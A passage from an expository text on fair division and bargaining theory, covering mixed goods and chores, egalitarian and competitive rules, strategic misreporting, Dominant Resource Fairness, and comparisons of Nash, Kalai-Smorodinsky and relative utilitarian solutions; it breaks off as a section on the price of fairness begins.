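Bogomolnaia and colleagues sort division problems into three types. A problem is positive if some division gives positive utility to everyone who likes at least one item and zero to everyone who likes none. It is negative if every division gives somebody negative utility. Null problems fall between these two types, and the only way to avoid giving anyone negative utility is to give everyone exactly zero.

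Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the competitive rule puts everyone on the same side of zero:

- In a positive problem, it maximises the product of utilities among the people who like at least one item. There is only one competitive list of utilities, and nobody falls below zero.
- In a negative problem, everyone ends below zero. As with pure bads, there can be several competitive outcomes, which are critical points of the product of disutilities.
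- In a null problem, everyone gets zero.

This follows from the equal budgets. If everyone has 1 to spend, nobody ends with utility below zero, because they could always buy nothing. If everyone has to earn 1 more than they spend, nobody can end with utility above zero. Anyone who did could double their bundle, which would double their utility and earn even more than required. They could keep doubling forever, so they would have no best bundle and the prices could not be competitive.

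Suppose two workers share two tasks and a bonus, which both value at λ. The first task lowers person 1's utility by 1 and person 2's by 2, and the second lowers them by 3 and 1. If each does the task they mind less, each loses 1, so a bonus worth 2 is just enough to compensate them both. The problem is therefore positive when λ is above 2, null when it is 2 and negative when it is below 2. As λ falls from 4 to −3 in steps of 1, the number of competitive outcomes takes every value from one to four.

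With a bonus of exactly 2, the competitive rule splits it equally, and both workers end at zero. The 2016 formula gives person 1 only 9/22 of the bonus. Person 1 ends at about −0.18 and person 2 at about 0.18, so person 1 would have preferred no job and no bonus.

Whether this matters depends on what happens to someone who leaves. Suppose person 2 in the dog example can move out and leave both the dog and the gardening behind. Person 2 will refuse the egalitarian division, which is worth −0.71 to them. Person 1 would be left with a utility of 2, less than the 2.29 from the egalitarian division, so that division would let person 1 profit from person 2's inability to leave. Some division benefits both of them, and a rule that doesn't select such a division is hard to defend.

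But if both signed a lease that makes them jointly responsible for the garden, person 2 never had the option of "nothing". An equal split is then the natural starting point, and the egalitarian rule makes each of them better off than that by 9/7. The competitive rule makes person 2 better off by 2.25 and person 1 no better off, even though person 1 does all the gardening. Person 1 can fairly complain, because the improvement comes from person 1's willingness to do work that person 2 hates.

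The egalitarian rule always avoids this complaint. Whenever the equal split is not Pareto optimal, it leaves everyone strictly above their fair share. With two people, this follows from the same mixing argument as in bargaining.

A rule can equalise fractions and still keep everyone on the same side of zero. Bogomolnaia and colleagues mention such a rule in passing, to show that one of their theorems needs all its axioms. In positive problems, it equalises Uᵢ/Pᵢ among the people who like something and gives zero to the rest. In negative problems, it equalises Uᵢ/(−Nᵢ), the fraction of the worst possible outcome. It agrees with the egalitarian rule for pure goods and for pure bads. In both versions of the dog example, it gives the competitive utilities, so person 1 again gets only the fair share.

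This rule never gives anyone less than the fair share. In a positive problem where everyone agrees which items are good and which are bad, person i could take all the bads and just enough extra of every good to bring everyone to the same fraction of their own Pᵢ. That fraction would be (1 − Nᵢ/Pᵢ)/n, which is person i's fair share divided by Pᵢ, and the rule picks a fraction at least as high. However, the rule does not guarantee a strict gain over an equal split. It seems the better choice when people are free to leave, while the 2016 formula seems better when they own the bundle jointly and cannot get out of their share of the bads.

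### Hating something you never receive

At a common fraction t, the 2016 formula gives person i a utility of

Uᵢ = (1 − t)Fᵢ + tPᵢ.

Suppose person i starts to dislike an item more, although somebody else has all of it. Nᵢ rises, so person i's fair share falls, and person i needs less utility to reach any given fraction of it. The common fraction can then rise, which benefits the other people. With two people, the other person's gain has to come from person i.

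In the dog example, person 1 keeps the dog under the egalitarian rule, so person 2's feelings about it should perhaps not matter. But they matter a lot:

| Person 2's value for the dog | Person 2's share of gardening, egalitarian | Person 2's share, competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | A quarter of the dog, no gardening |
| 0 | 25% | Nothing |
| −1 | 29% | Nothing |
| −5 | 40% | Nothing |

If person 2 dislikes the dog by an amount c, the egalitarian rule assigns them a fraction (5 + c)/(20 + c) of the gardening, so someone with a severe allergy would do nearly all of it. Under the rule, being spared the dog counts as a large benefit to person 2, who must do more gardening in return, even though person 1 loves the dog and would never have given it up.

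This result is defensible if an equal split is a real threat, since person 2 would otherwise have to live with the dog half the time. Without that threat, I find it hard to see why person 1 should be compensated for keeping a dog they want. The rule for bads has the same weakness, as the chore specialists showed, but there the other person at least takes on something unpleasant.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that if someone dislikes an item that others want, we can replace that dislike by zero without changing the competitive division. An item that some people like and others dislike therefore counts as a good, and only items that nobody likes can be bads or neutral.

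However, the competitive rule also behaves oddly here. If person 2 values the dog even slightly, say at 0.01, they still get a quarter of it, because the rule depends only on the ratios of each person's values. If they value it at zero, they get none of it, and person 1's utility jumps from 1 to 2. The egalitarian rule changes smoothly at this point.

### Three or more people

With two people, a Pareto optimal division with equal relative gains always exists, but with three or more, equalizing relative gains can be very wasteful. Suppose three people share a single item, which persons 1 and 2 value at 1 and person 3 at −1. For persons 1 and 2, the fair share is worth ⅓ and the best outcome 1. For person 3, the fair share is worth −⅓ and the best outcome 0. If everyone has a relative gain of t, persons 1 and 2 must each receive ⅓ + ⅔t of the item, and person 3 must receive ⅓ − ⅓t. These shares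 add up to 1 + t, so t must be 0. Equal relative gains therefore require an equal split, which gives a third of the item to person 3, who does not want it, although the other two would like more.

As with goods, the remedy is leximin, which gives persons 1 and 2 half of the item each and person 3 none. Their relative gains are ¼, ¼ and 1.

Leximin still gives a strict gain over an equal split, by the same argument as for goods. The argument needs only one new step, which shows that people left at their fair share hold nothing they dislike. If they did, moving some of it to those above them would improve the outcome under leximin.

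A chore that everyone dislikes makes equality easier to reach, because people can use it like money to compensate each other. Suppose the three people also have to share a chore, and doing all of it would reduce any one person's utility by 1. Person 3 can do half of it and the other two a quarter each. The utilities are then ¼, ¼ and −½, and everyone's relative gain is exactly ¼.

This division is Pareto optimal, but person 3 does twice as much of the chore as the others and gets nothing pleasant in return. If person 3 were indifferent to the first item instead of disliking it, they would do only 2/7 of the chore. The competitive rule treats both cases as null problems. It splits the item and the chore between persons 1 and 2, who enjoy the item exactly enough to make up for the work, and gives person 3 neither.

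### When the items cannot be split

Most recent research on mixed bundles concerns items that cannot be split. In *Equitable Allocation for Mixtures of Goods and Chores*, Hosseini and Sethia (2025) study equitable divisions, which give everyone the same unscaled utility. Exact equality is usually impossible with such items, so they allow inequality between two people if removing one good from the better-off person's share or one chore from the worse-off person's would eliminate it.

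When there are only goods or only chores, such a division always exists. With mixed items it may not, and the smallest example has two people and two items. Alice values each item at −1 and Bob values each at 1. If they take one each, Alice has −1 and Bob has 1. Removing Alice's item raises her to 0, still below Bob's 1, and removing Bob's lowers him to 0, still above Alice's −1. Giving both items to one person also fails. Hosseini and Sethia prove that deciding whether a suitable division exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely.

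They trace the problem to the value of the whole bundle, which is −2 for Alice and 2 for Bob. A natural response is to require everyone's values to add up to the same total. They show that, under this restriction, a suitable division always exists if every value is −1, 0 or 1.

For other values, equal totals do little to put people's utilities on a common scale. In one of their examples, person 1 values two items at 10 and −15, and person 2 values them at −2 and −3. Both totals are −5, but the most person 1 can get is 10, while the most person 2 can get is 0. If the items could be split, equalizing utilities would give each person about −0.83, while the 2016 formula would give them 2.5 and −1.5, respectively.

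Equal utilities and equal relative gains coincide under a stronger restriction, in which everyone's positive values add up to one fixed number and everyone's negative values add up to another. Pᵢ and Nᵢ are then the same for all, so everyone has the same fair share and the same best outcome. Hosseini and Sethia prove that under this restriction, two people can always reach equality up to one item. A points form could impose it by giving each person 100 points for the things they want and 100 for the things they do not, but this would treat someone with one trivial complaint as having as much to lose as someone facing ruin.

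No restriction on totals is needed if people agree about which items are good and which are bad. At each step, the poorest person takes their favourite remaining good. Once the goods run out, the richest person at each step gets the remaining chore they dislike most. The result is always equal up to one item. Bilò, Loebl and Vinci (2025) reach the same conclusion with a similar method in *On Almost Fair and Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Items for Non-monotone Valuations*.

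They also study a weaker standard, which allows removing both a good from the richer person and a chore from the poorer one. Alice and Bob can meet it by taking one item each, since the removals leave both with nothing. Bilò and colleagues prove that such a division always exists if no bundle has negative value to anyone, or if none has positive value to anyone. With additive utilities, those conditions leave only goods or only chores, so the result helps with mixed items only when an item's value depends on what else a person has.

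Equality up to one item can also conflict with Pareto optimality, even when everyone has the same positive total and the same negative total. In an example by Hosseini and Sethia, Alice likes three of six items, and Bob and Clara both like only the other three. Each person values the items they like at 1 and the rest at −1. Any Pareto optimal division gives Alice her three items, so she has 3, while either Bob or Clara has at most 1. Removing one item from Alice still leaves her with 2, which is more than that person has.

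Mixing goods and bads also complicates envy-freeness. *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2025) reports that with mixed items, there is not always an allocation that limits envy to a single item and rules out every improvement, including those that would split items. Both are possible together when the items are all goods or all chores.

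## Can participants gain by misreporting their preferences?

An arbitrator who divides items by people's values has to rely on what they report. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by reporting false values. Splitting every item equally is strategyproof, because the reports make no difference, but it is wasteful. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that with additive utilities, no Pareto optimal rule that treats people with identical values alike is strategyproof. People can therefore manipulate both the egalitarian and the competitive rule, but it is much easier to see which lie will help under the egalitarian rule.

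### Exaggerating what the others receive

A and B divided their house, car and boat by Adjusted Winner. A assigned the three items 50, 30 and 20 points, and B assigned them 40, 20 and 40. Both reported honestly, and A received the car and 5/9 of the house, worth 57.8 of A's points.

Suppose A guesses that B will get the boat, moves 4 points from the car to the boat, and reports 50 for the house, 26 for the car and 24 for the boat. A still gets the car, but now keeps 60 per cent of the house. Each person has 56 points by the reported values, but A has 60 by A's true values. A's report understates the value of the car, which A receives, and overstates the value of the boat, which B receives. A therefore appears to get a smaller fraction of the whole, and the rule gives A more of the house to make up for it.

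A bigger lie can backfire. If A moves 6 points instead of 4, the reports make the car the item A loses least by giving up. A then keeps the whole house but only 23 per cent of the car. Together these are truly worth 56.8 points to A, less than A would have got by being honest.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that a person gains by overstating the value of goods of which they receive nothing, or by understating the value of goods they receive in full. This holds if the person is truthful about any good they share and the lie does not change which people receive some of each item. With bads, a person gains by overstating their dislike of the chores they do, or by understating their dislike of the chores others do. In the earlier example with two jobs, person 1 dislikes both at 8, and person 2 dislikes them at 2 and 4. Person 2 does job a, and person 1 does 86 per cent of job b. If person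 1 claims to dislike job a at only 6, their share of job b falls to 81 per cent.

The proof for bads compares the old division, made when everyone is honest, with the new one, made after one participant lies. In the old division, everyone bears the same fraction λ of their total burden, but by the false report the liar bears a larger fraction μ. If the new common fraction were μ or more, everyone else would bear more than before and the liar would bear at least as much by the false report, so the new division would not be Pareto optimal. The new fraction must therefore be below μ, so the liar's reported burden is lower than in the old division. The true burden falls by the same amount, because the report is false only about chores that the liar does completely or not at all, and these are the same in both divisions because the pattern is unchanged.

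Person 1 can gain by lying in the four-good problem, where the lemma's conditions do not hold and a new good made person 1 worse off under the egalitarian rule. Person 1 values the goods at 3, 1, 1 and 0, and gets 55/59 of the first good by reporting honestly. If person 1 instead reports 5/2 for the first good, all of that good is worth 5/9 of person 1's reported total. Persons 2 and 3 also get 5/9 of their totals from the other goods, so person 1 gets all of the first good. Reporting 6/5 for both the second and the third good has the same effect.

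Person 1 can do better still by reporting a value of 1 for each of the first three goods. The rule then gives person 1 all of the first good and 2/9 of the second and third, which raises person 1's true utility from 2.80 to 3.44. To find this lie, person 1 has to know the others' values fairly well, whereas A in the divorce only had to guess who would get the boat.

### Why lost bids do not matter under the competitive rule

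Bogomolnaia and colleagues call a person's value for an item a lost bid if that person receives none of it. Their axiom, independence of lost bids, requires a rule to keep choosing the same division if someone lowers a lost bid for a good or raises one for a bad. The egalitarian rule violates this axiom because lost bids count in a person's total value for all the items.

The competitive rule satisfies this condition. For A and B, the competitive prices are 10/13 for the house, 6/13 for the car and 10/13 for the boat. A spends a budget of 1 on the car and 70 per cent of the house. The boat costs as much as the house, so A buys none of it if A values it at less than 50. A can therefore report 0, 20 or 40 for the boat without changing the outcome, provided the values for the house and car stay in the same ratio.

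This removes a kind of lie that is tempting because it is hard to detect. An arbitrator can sometimes check later how much a person uses something they received, but it is much harder to check how much they would have enjoyed something they never got.

Under the competitive rule, a person can still gain by misreporting the value of items they receive. Suppose person 1 wants only good a, person 3 wants only good b, and person 2 values a at α and b at 1. If person 2 buys some of both, the best report for a is √α. Person 2 should therefore understate a true value of 1.44 as 1.2, but overstate a true value of 0.64 as 0.8. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that whether to overstate or understate depends on everyone's values, so a person needs much more information to find a useful lie than under the egalitarian rule.

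For goods, the competitive rule is the only rule that always determines each person's utility uniquely and satisfies independence of lost bids, Pareto optimality and equal treatment of people with identical values. This remains true if the fair-share guarantee replaces equal treatment.

The proof starts with the case where everyone values each item at its competitive price. Any division is then Pareto optimal, and equal treatment requires everyone to receive goods of the same total price. The competitive division meets this requirement, so the rule must select it. Multiplying each person's values by the utility they truly get at the competitive division does not affect the choice. The resulting values are correct for every item the person receives, and correct or too high for every other item. Lowering the lost bids to their true level gives the original problem, and by independence of lost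 bids the competitive division is still chosen. For bads, the same argument shows only that the rule must include all the competitive divisions.

### When people need resources in fixed proportions

The lies above work because people can substitute one item for another. But a computing task that needs one processor and 4 gigabytes of memory cannot use a second processor without more memory. When items cannot be substituted in this way, equalising relative gains gives a rule called Dominant Resource Fairness, which Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011 for sharing computing resources.

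Suppose person i needs a fraction dᵢₖ of the total stock of resource k for each task. If person i receives a fraction zᵢₖ of each resource, the number of tasks they can run is

uᵢ = the smallest value of zᵢₖ/dᵢₖ over the resources that i needs.

With the whole stock, they could run 1/Dᵢ tasks, where Dᵢ is the largest of the fractions dᵢₖ. The relative gain is therefore

uᵢ / (1/Dᵢ) = uᵢDᵢ.

Person i's dominant share is the fraction they use of the total stock of their dominant resource. A person's dominant resource is the one whose stock is used up by the largest fraction with each task they perform. Dominant Resource Fairness equalises dominant shares and makes them as large as possible, so it is the egalitarian division rule for people with such needs.

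For example, A and B share 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. A's dominant resource is memory, at 4/18 = 2/9 per task, and B's is processors, at 3/9 = 1/3 per task. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, equal dominant shares require

2x/9 = y/3, so y = 2x/3.

Together they use x + 3y = 3x CPUs. The limit of 9 gives x = 3 and y = 2, so both have dominant shares of 2/3. They use 14 GB of memory, and the other 4 GB stay idle because no CPUs are left.

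If A claims to need 6 GB per task, A receives 13.5 GB but only 2.25 CPUs. If A claims to need only 2 GB, A receives 4.5 CPUs but only 9 GB. Either way, A can run 2.25 tasks instead of 3.

To see why no lie can help, suppose everyone needs some of every resource and one person runs more tasks by lying. They must then receive more of every resource than before, including their true dominant resource. Their reported dominant share is at least as large as their share of that resource, so the common dominant share has risen. Everyone else therefore runs more tasks and uses more of every resource too. But this is impossible, because at least one resource was already used up when everyone was honest. Nobody has a losing bid to exaggerate either, since everyone receives some of everything they need.

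In this setting, the competitive rule is the one people can manipulate. It maximises the product of A's and B's task counts, which gives A about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6. If B pretends to need 4 GB per task instead of 1, the rule gives B enough processors for 2.25 tasks.

Dominant Resource Fairness also guarantees fair shares and rules out envy. If A could run more tasks with B's resources, B would hold a larger fraction of A's dominant resource than A does. B's dominant share would then be larger than A's, but the rule makes the two shares equal. *Fair Allocation Without Trade* (Gutman and Nisan, 2012) extends this notion of fairness, and a rival one from computer science, to a wider family of preferences.

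The rule still lacks resource monotonicity. Suppose the memory doubles to 36 GB, although 4 GB were idle before. A could now run 9 tasks alone instead of 4.5, so each task is only 1/9 of A's maximum. Equal shares now give A 4.5 tasks and B 1.5, so B loses half a task because of memory that B did not need. When people need goods in fixed proportions, no rule can combine resource monotonicity with Pareto optimality and fair shares.

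People can also gain by posing as more than one person. If A opens a second account in the original example, and the system treats the accounts as separate people, A can run about 4.2 tasks and B only 1.4. The proof above doesn't cover this case because it assumes that everybody has one account.

### Moulin's bidding game

Another approach is to let people bargain under rules that lead them to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so that the arbitrator does not need to ask for their utilities. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, describes the game that Hervé Moulin designed for this purpose in 1984. With two players, it works like this:

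1. Each player bids a probability between 0 and 1. The higher bidder becomes the proposer, and a rule fixed in advance settles ties.
2. The proposer offers an agreement. If the other player accepts, the game ends with that agreement.
3. If the other player refuses, a lottery gives them the right to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with a probability equal to the winning bid. If they lose the lottery, there is no agreement.

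A player who wins the lottery is in effect a dictator, because the opponent will accept anything that is no worse than disagreement. A high bid wins the right to propose, but it also gives the other player a better chance of becoming dictator after refusing the offer, so the proposer has to offer more.

In Alice and George's joint venture, Alice would gain 30 dollars as dictator and George would gain 70. If the winning bid is p, refusing is worth 30p to Alice and 70p to George. When Alice proposes, she offers George exactly 70p and keeps the most this allows, which is 35(1 − p) on the relevant part of the outer edge. When George proposes, he offers Alice 30p.

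At p = 0.5, Alice gets 17.5 dollars as proposer and 15 as responder, so she would rather outbid George. At p = 0.6, she gets 14 as proposer and 18 as responder, so she would rather let him win. She is indifferent when

35(1 − p) = 30p

p = 7/13.

George is indifferent at the same bid. This is the common relative gain of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so the players reach that agreement.

Serrano explains why this is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium payoff, meaning the only one that does not depend on threats a player would be unwilling to carry out. Whatever bid p George makes, Alice can match it and propose if ties go to her, or bid slightly less and let him propose. She can therefore secure the larger of 35(1 − p) and 30p, at least approximately. The outcome is Pareto optimal, so George does best by keeping her gain as low as possible, which he does by bidding 7/13.

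The threat to take everything distinguishes this game from those that lead to the Nash solution. In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, patient players only make offers close to the final agreement. In Serrano's example, two people split a dollar, and player 2 cares very little about money beyond the first 50 cents. The offers in Rubinstein's game approach an equal split, but Moulin's game gives player 1 nearly two thirds of the dollar. Being dictator is worth hardly more to player 2 than getting 50 cents, so player 2 has little to gain from refusing an offer.

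Moulin's rules refer to offers and probabilities, so the arbitrator does not have to choose a scale for anyone's utility. Rules of this kind cannot in general produce the equal-gains solution, because it depends on the units of utility, which do not affect how people play.

The game requires the players to know each other's preferences, because otherwise they could not work out which offers the other will accept. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) makes the same assumption for a related game that leads to the relative utilitarian solution. Moulin also assumes that each player's best outcome leaves the others with no gain, as it does for Alice and George.

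With three or more players, Moulin's game leads to the original Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which can be wasteful. Goel and Krishnaswamy show that a simple extension to leximin fails. In this extension, players bid by promising a relative gain to every player, and the bid that ranks highest under leximin wins. In one example, leximin gives three players 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. But player 2 can win by bidding 0.6 for player 1, 1 for player 2 and 0.65 for player 3, and then propose an agreement that gives player 3 only 0.65. Player 2 cannot actually get 1, but nobody tests that claim because the other players can only challenge the promises made to them.

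Goel and Krishnaswamy avoid this by having players choose between two proposals at a time, as in a knockout tournament. Each comparison is based only on the players who would prefer the other proposal, and leximin's choice wins against every alternative. The game is considerably more complicated than Moulin's, which limits its practical appeal.

### What happens if everybody distorts their utility?

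If both people lie, the result may still be reasonable. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people who report utility functions, which a bargaining solution then uses to divide several goods between them. They may report any increasing, concave function, so they can pretend to be more or less cautious than they are, but they cannot pretend to enjoy risk.

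With a single good, the best lie is to claim to be risk-neutral, because both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give less to a more risk-averse person. If both participants do this, they get equal shares. Sobel proved that, with several goods, any competitive division with equal incomes under the true utilities can result from an equilibrium of the reporting game. In these competitive divisions, nobody may buy more of a good than exists. The theorem covers a class of solutions that includes both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky.

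The divorce shows how this can happen. Suppose A and B both report the competitive prices as their values, about 38.5 points for the house, 23 for the car and 38.5 for the boat. The egalitarian rule guarantees B at least half of the total by B's report. Whatever A reports, A's share therefore costs no more than half the total at these prices, which is A's competitive budget. The best bundle A can buy with this budget is the car and 70 per cent of the house, so A cannot do better than that. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither gains by changing their report. Since their reports are identical, many divisions give them equal points, and the tie-breaking rule must select the competitive one. Sobel's game lets the players choose tie-breaking rules along with their reports.

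In this equilibrium, A has 65 true points and B has 52, compared with 57.8 each if both are honest. With these reports, the egalitarian rule produces the competitive division. But A and B can find them only if they know the competitive prices, which depend on both people's true values. Two people who lie without this knowledge could easily end up with a wasteful division.

### Promising part of the gain in advance

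A bargainer can also change the outcome openly, without lying. Saglam (2022), in *Two-Player Bargaining Problems with Unilateral Pre-donation*, traces this idea to Murat Sertel, who introduced it in 1992. A pre-donation is a binding promise to give the other player a fixed fraction θ of whatever one gains. If player 1 makes the promise, an agreement with gains (x₁, x₂) becomes

((1 − θ)x₁, x₂ + θx₁).

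The bargaining solution then applies to the new feasible set.

Alice and George could not originally pay each other on the side. Suppose George can now promise Alice a third of his gain. Plan Q changes from (20, 30) to (30, 20), and plan R from (0, 70) to about (23.3, 46.7). Alice's best possible gain stays at 30 dollars, but George's falls from 70 to 46.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 84 per cent of their best possible gain, which is 25.2 dollars for Alice and 39.2 for George. Both do better than they would have without the promise, when Alice would have gained 16.2 dollars and George 37.7.

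Both can gain because plan R produces the most money in total, and the promise makes it much more attractive to Alice. They now use R 72 per cent of the time instead of 19 per cent. However, George would not want to share everything freely, because he gets 4.2 dollars more with the limited promise. If they could divide the 70 dollars from plan R in any way they liked, each could hope for all of it, so the solution would give them 35 dollars each.

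*Kalai-Smorodinsky and Maschler-Perles Solutions under Pre-donation* finds that when the outer edge is a straight line, the player with the higher ideal payoff has a reason to make such a promise in all but one special case. Akin, Platt and Sertel (2011), in *The n-person Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution under pre-donations*, extend the analysis to more players in a class of simple problems and find that equilibrium promises leave nobody worse off than the original solution would. Akin and Sertel, in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution Manipulated by Pre-Donations is Concessionary*, show that the players with larger ideal payoffs are the ones who reshape the problem in this way.

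Saglam also works out the best promise under the equal-gains solution, which in the joint venture is half of George's gain. This gives each player 35 dollars instead of 22.5. George's gain always equals Alice's under that solution, so he wants the total to be as large as possible. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky he should promise only a third, because a larger promise would raise Alice's best possible gain above 30 dollars and strengthen her claim.

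## What is lost by equalising fractions instead of adding them up?

The relative utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the relative gains that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalises. In the joint venture, it picks plan Q, where the relative gains add up to 1.10, compared with 1.08 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The difference can be much larger in other cases, and Peitler argues that a group that follows ordinary decision theory has to prefer the larger total.

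### An argument from lotteries

Suppose an arbitrator has to give one indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a coin flip over either outright award. But an arbitrator whose preferences obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes, because the lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values.

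Peitler turns this into an axiom, in a model where a solution may select several agreements. The axiom, called no benefit of randomisation, requires that any agreement a solution selects when lotteries are impossible is still selected when they become possible. A second axiom, convexity, requires that if a solution selects two agreements from a convex set, it also selects every mixture of them.

Peitler shows that the older solutions fail the first axiom by considering all pairs of utilities between 0 and 1 in which u₁ or u₂ is at most x. If x is 0.2, either person can have more than 0.2, but not both. Without lotteries, the Nash solution selects (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects (0.2, 0.2), the highest feasible point on the diagonal. With lotteries, both solutions select (0.6, 0.6) instead, or ((1 + x)/2, (1 + x)/2) in general.

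Peitler proves that only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies the two axioms together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, restricted independence and weak symmetry, which requires only that the set of chosen agreements be symmetric if the feasible set is.

For two people, the proof starts with the set of five points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, x) and (x, 1). Pareto optimality and weak symmetry make the solution pick both (1, x) and (x, 1). The first new axiom makes it still pick both when lotteries become possible, and the second makes it pick the whole line between them, where u₁ + u₂ = 1 + x. Take any problem with the ideal point (1, 1), and choose x so that 1 + x is the largest total it allows. The problem fits inside the set with lotteries and touches that line. Restricted independence then makes the solution pick exactly the points where the problem touches the line, which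 are the points with the largest total.

The first axiom has no effect if every feasible set is convex, as Nash assumed and as Kalai and Smorodinsky also assumed. A family that can divide an estate into fractions can use the egalitarian division rule without drawing lots, so the argument matters most for things that people cannot share.

Peitler also requires the group's preferences to be consistent only within each problem. When the new plan raised George's largest gain from 70 to 100 dollars, the sum of the relative gains under plan Q fell to 0.97. The relative utilitarian solution then ranks Q below all mixtures of plan P and the new plan, and it ranks those mixtures equally, including P alone, which gives George nothing. Adding the new plan therefore switched the group's preference from Q to P. Many decision theorists would also call it irrational for a single person to change their mind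 in this way.

The relative utilitarian solution also violates individual monotonicity. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's counterexample, its choice changes in the same way as the Nash solution's, leaving player 2 worse off. Peitler leaves monotonicity out because he sees no obvious way to extend it to solutions that pick several agreements, but the relative utilitarian solution picks only one agreement from each set in this example.

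### Is a coin flip fairer than an award?

The best-known reply goes back to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. Unlike an outright award, a coin flip gives both people a chance. If this kind of fairness matters, a group can reasonably prefer the coin flip to either award, and expected-utility theory is the wrong standard for its decisions.

Peitler answers that fairness requires equal consideration for everyone, which need not lead to equal expected outcomes. He suspects that the coin flip appeals to us for three reasons that his model sets aside:

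- People may care about the procedure. Losing a public coin flip may hurt less than being passed over, but then the public flip gives them more utility, and a rational arbitrator can prefer it. The real test is a coin that the arbitrator flips in secret.
- A coin is the obvious way to break a tie, and the relative utilitarian solution allows this because it is indifferent between the two awards.
- A coin stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but the theory assumes an unbiased one.

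He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which says it decides clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence, since those arbitrators mostly decide who is right under a contract, not who should get something both parties have an equal claim to.

The answer about ties works only when the tie is exact. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a piano, and if Ann gets it, Ben can hear it through the wall, which is worth 1 per cent as much to him as owning it. Ann hears nothing if Ben gets it. Giving Ann the piano produces a total of 1.01 and giving it to Ben produces 1, so the relative utilitarian solution gives it to Ann for certain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses a lottery that Ann wins with a probability of 50.25 per cent. Each then has an expected relative gain of about 0.50, and the total is 1.005. Under the relative utilitarian solution, Ben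 loses nearly all of that expected gain so that the total can rise by half a per cent. None of Peitler's three reasons explains why this seems unfair, even if the arbitrator draws the lots in secret.

### How far apart are the solutions?

For two people, the Nash point lies between the relative utilitarian point and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, a result that *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) credits to X. Cao in 1982. In the joint venture, Alice gains most under the relative utilitarian solution, less under the Nash solution and least under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

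To see why, suppose that both people's gains are measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and that person 1 gets more than person 2 at the Nash point. Person 1 must then get less at the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, where the gains are equal. At the Nash point, no move can raise one person's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Because person 1's gain is larger, any move in person 2's favour takes more from person 1 than it gives person 2, which lowers the total. The largest total must therefore be at the Nash point or on the side of it away from the Kalai-Smorodinsky point.

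In the tariff example with a cautious candidate, the relative utilitarian solution sets the tariff at 0.25, lower than either Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, so adding up the gains is the worst of the three for the cautious side. Rachmilevitch also considers two people who divide a cake and have utilities xᵃ and xᵇ, with different exponents between 0 and 1, where a smaller exponent means stronger aversion to risk. The Nash solution is closer to the largest total when a + b is below 1, and closer to equality when it is above 1.

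With three people, the Nash solution need not give each person an amount between what the other two solutions give. If the three people's relative gains must satisfy 0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, person 2 gets 0.42 under Nash, compared with 0.40 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 0.375 under the relative utilitarian solution.

The Nash solution is a compromise between equal gains and the largest total, whereas Kalai-Smorodinsky is a compromise between equal gains and equal losses. In his 2012 paper on interpersonal comparisons, Rachmilevitch considers the equal-loss solution, under which everyone falls short of their ideal by the same amount. In the joint venture, it gives gains of (10, 50), while the equal-gains solution gives (22.5, 22.5). For two people, Kalai-Smorodinsky is the only scale-invariant solution that always gives each person at least the smaller of what these two solutions would give them.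 If we rescale the utilities so that both people have the same ideal gain, equal gains and equal losses lead to the same point, so the guarantee requires that point. If we replace the equal-loss solution with the one that maximises the plain sum of utilities, and also require that small changes in the problem have small effects, the only scale-invariant solution with this guarantee is Nash's.

In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) rescales every two-person problem so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), then measures how far apart two solutions can be. For Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, the largest distance is √5/6, or about 0.37. It occurs in the set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, 1) and (0, 1), where the Nash solution is (½, 1) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (⅔, ⅔).

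Steinerberger calls the two solutions remarkably close, but that seems too strong when player 2 gets everything under Nash and two thirds under Kalai-Smorodinsky. He thinks that Kalai-Smorodinsky ignores player 2's advantage here and that Nash perhaps overemphasises it. A continuous version of Raiffa's step-by-step procedure gives about (0.6, 0.8) here, and its result is never more than 0.21 from Nash or 0.20 from Kalai-Smorodinsky. Another solution draws a line from the disagreement point that cuts the feasible set into two equal areas, and picks the point where the line meets the outer edge. It stays within 0.10 of Kalai-Smorodinsky.

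The relative utilitarian solution can be much further from both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, up to 1/√2 (about 0.71). The distance approaches this limit in problems shaped like the piano example as Ben's benefit shrinks. Steinerberger compares the winner to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them. But the relative utilitarian solution gives Ann everything even though she gains hardly more from the piano than Ben would.

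### The price of fairness

Two solutions can be far apart and still have similar totals, as in the piano example. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure the loss directly as the "price of fairness", the percentage by which a fair solution's total utility falls short of the largest possible total.

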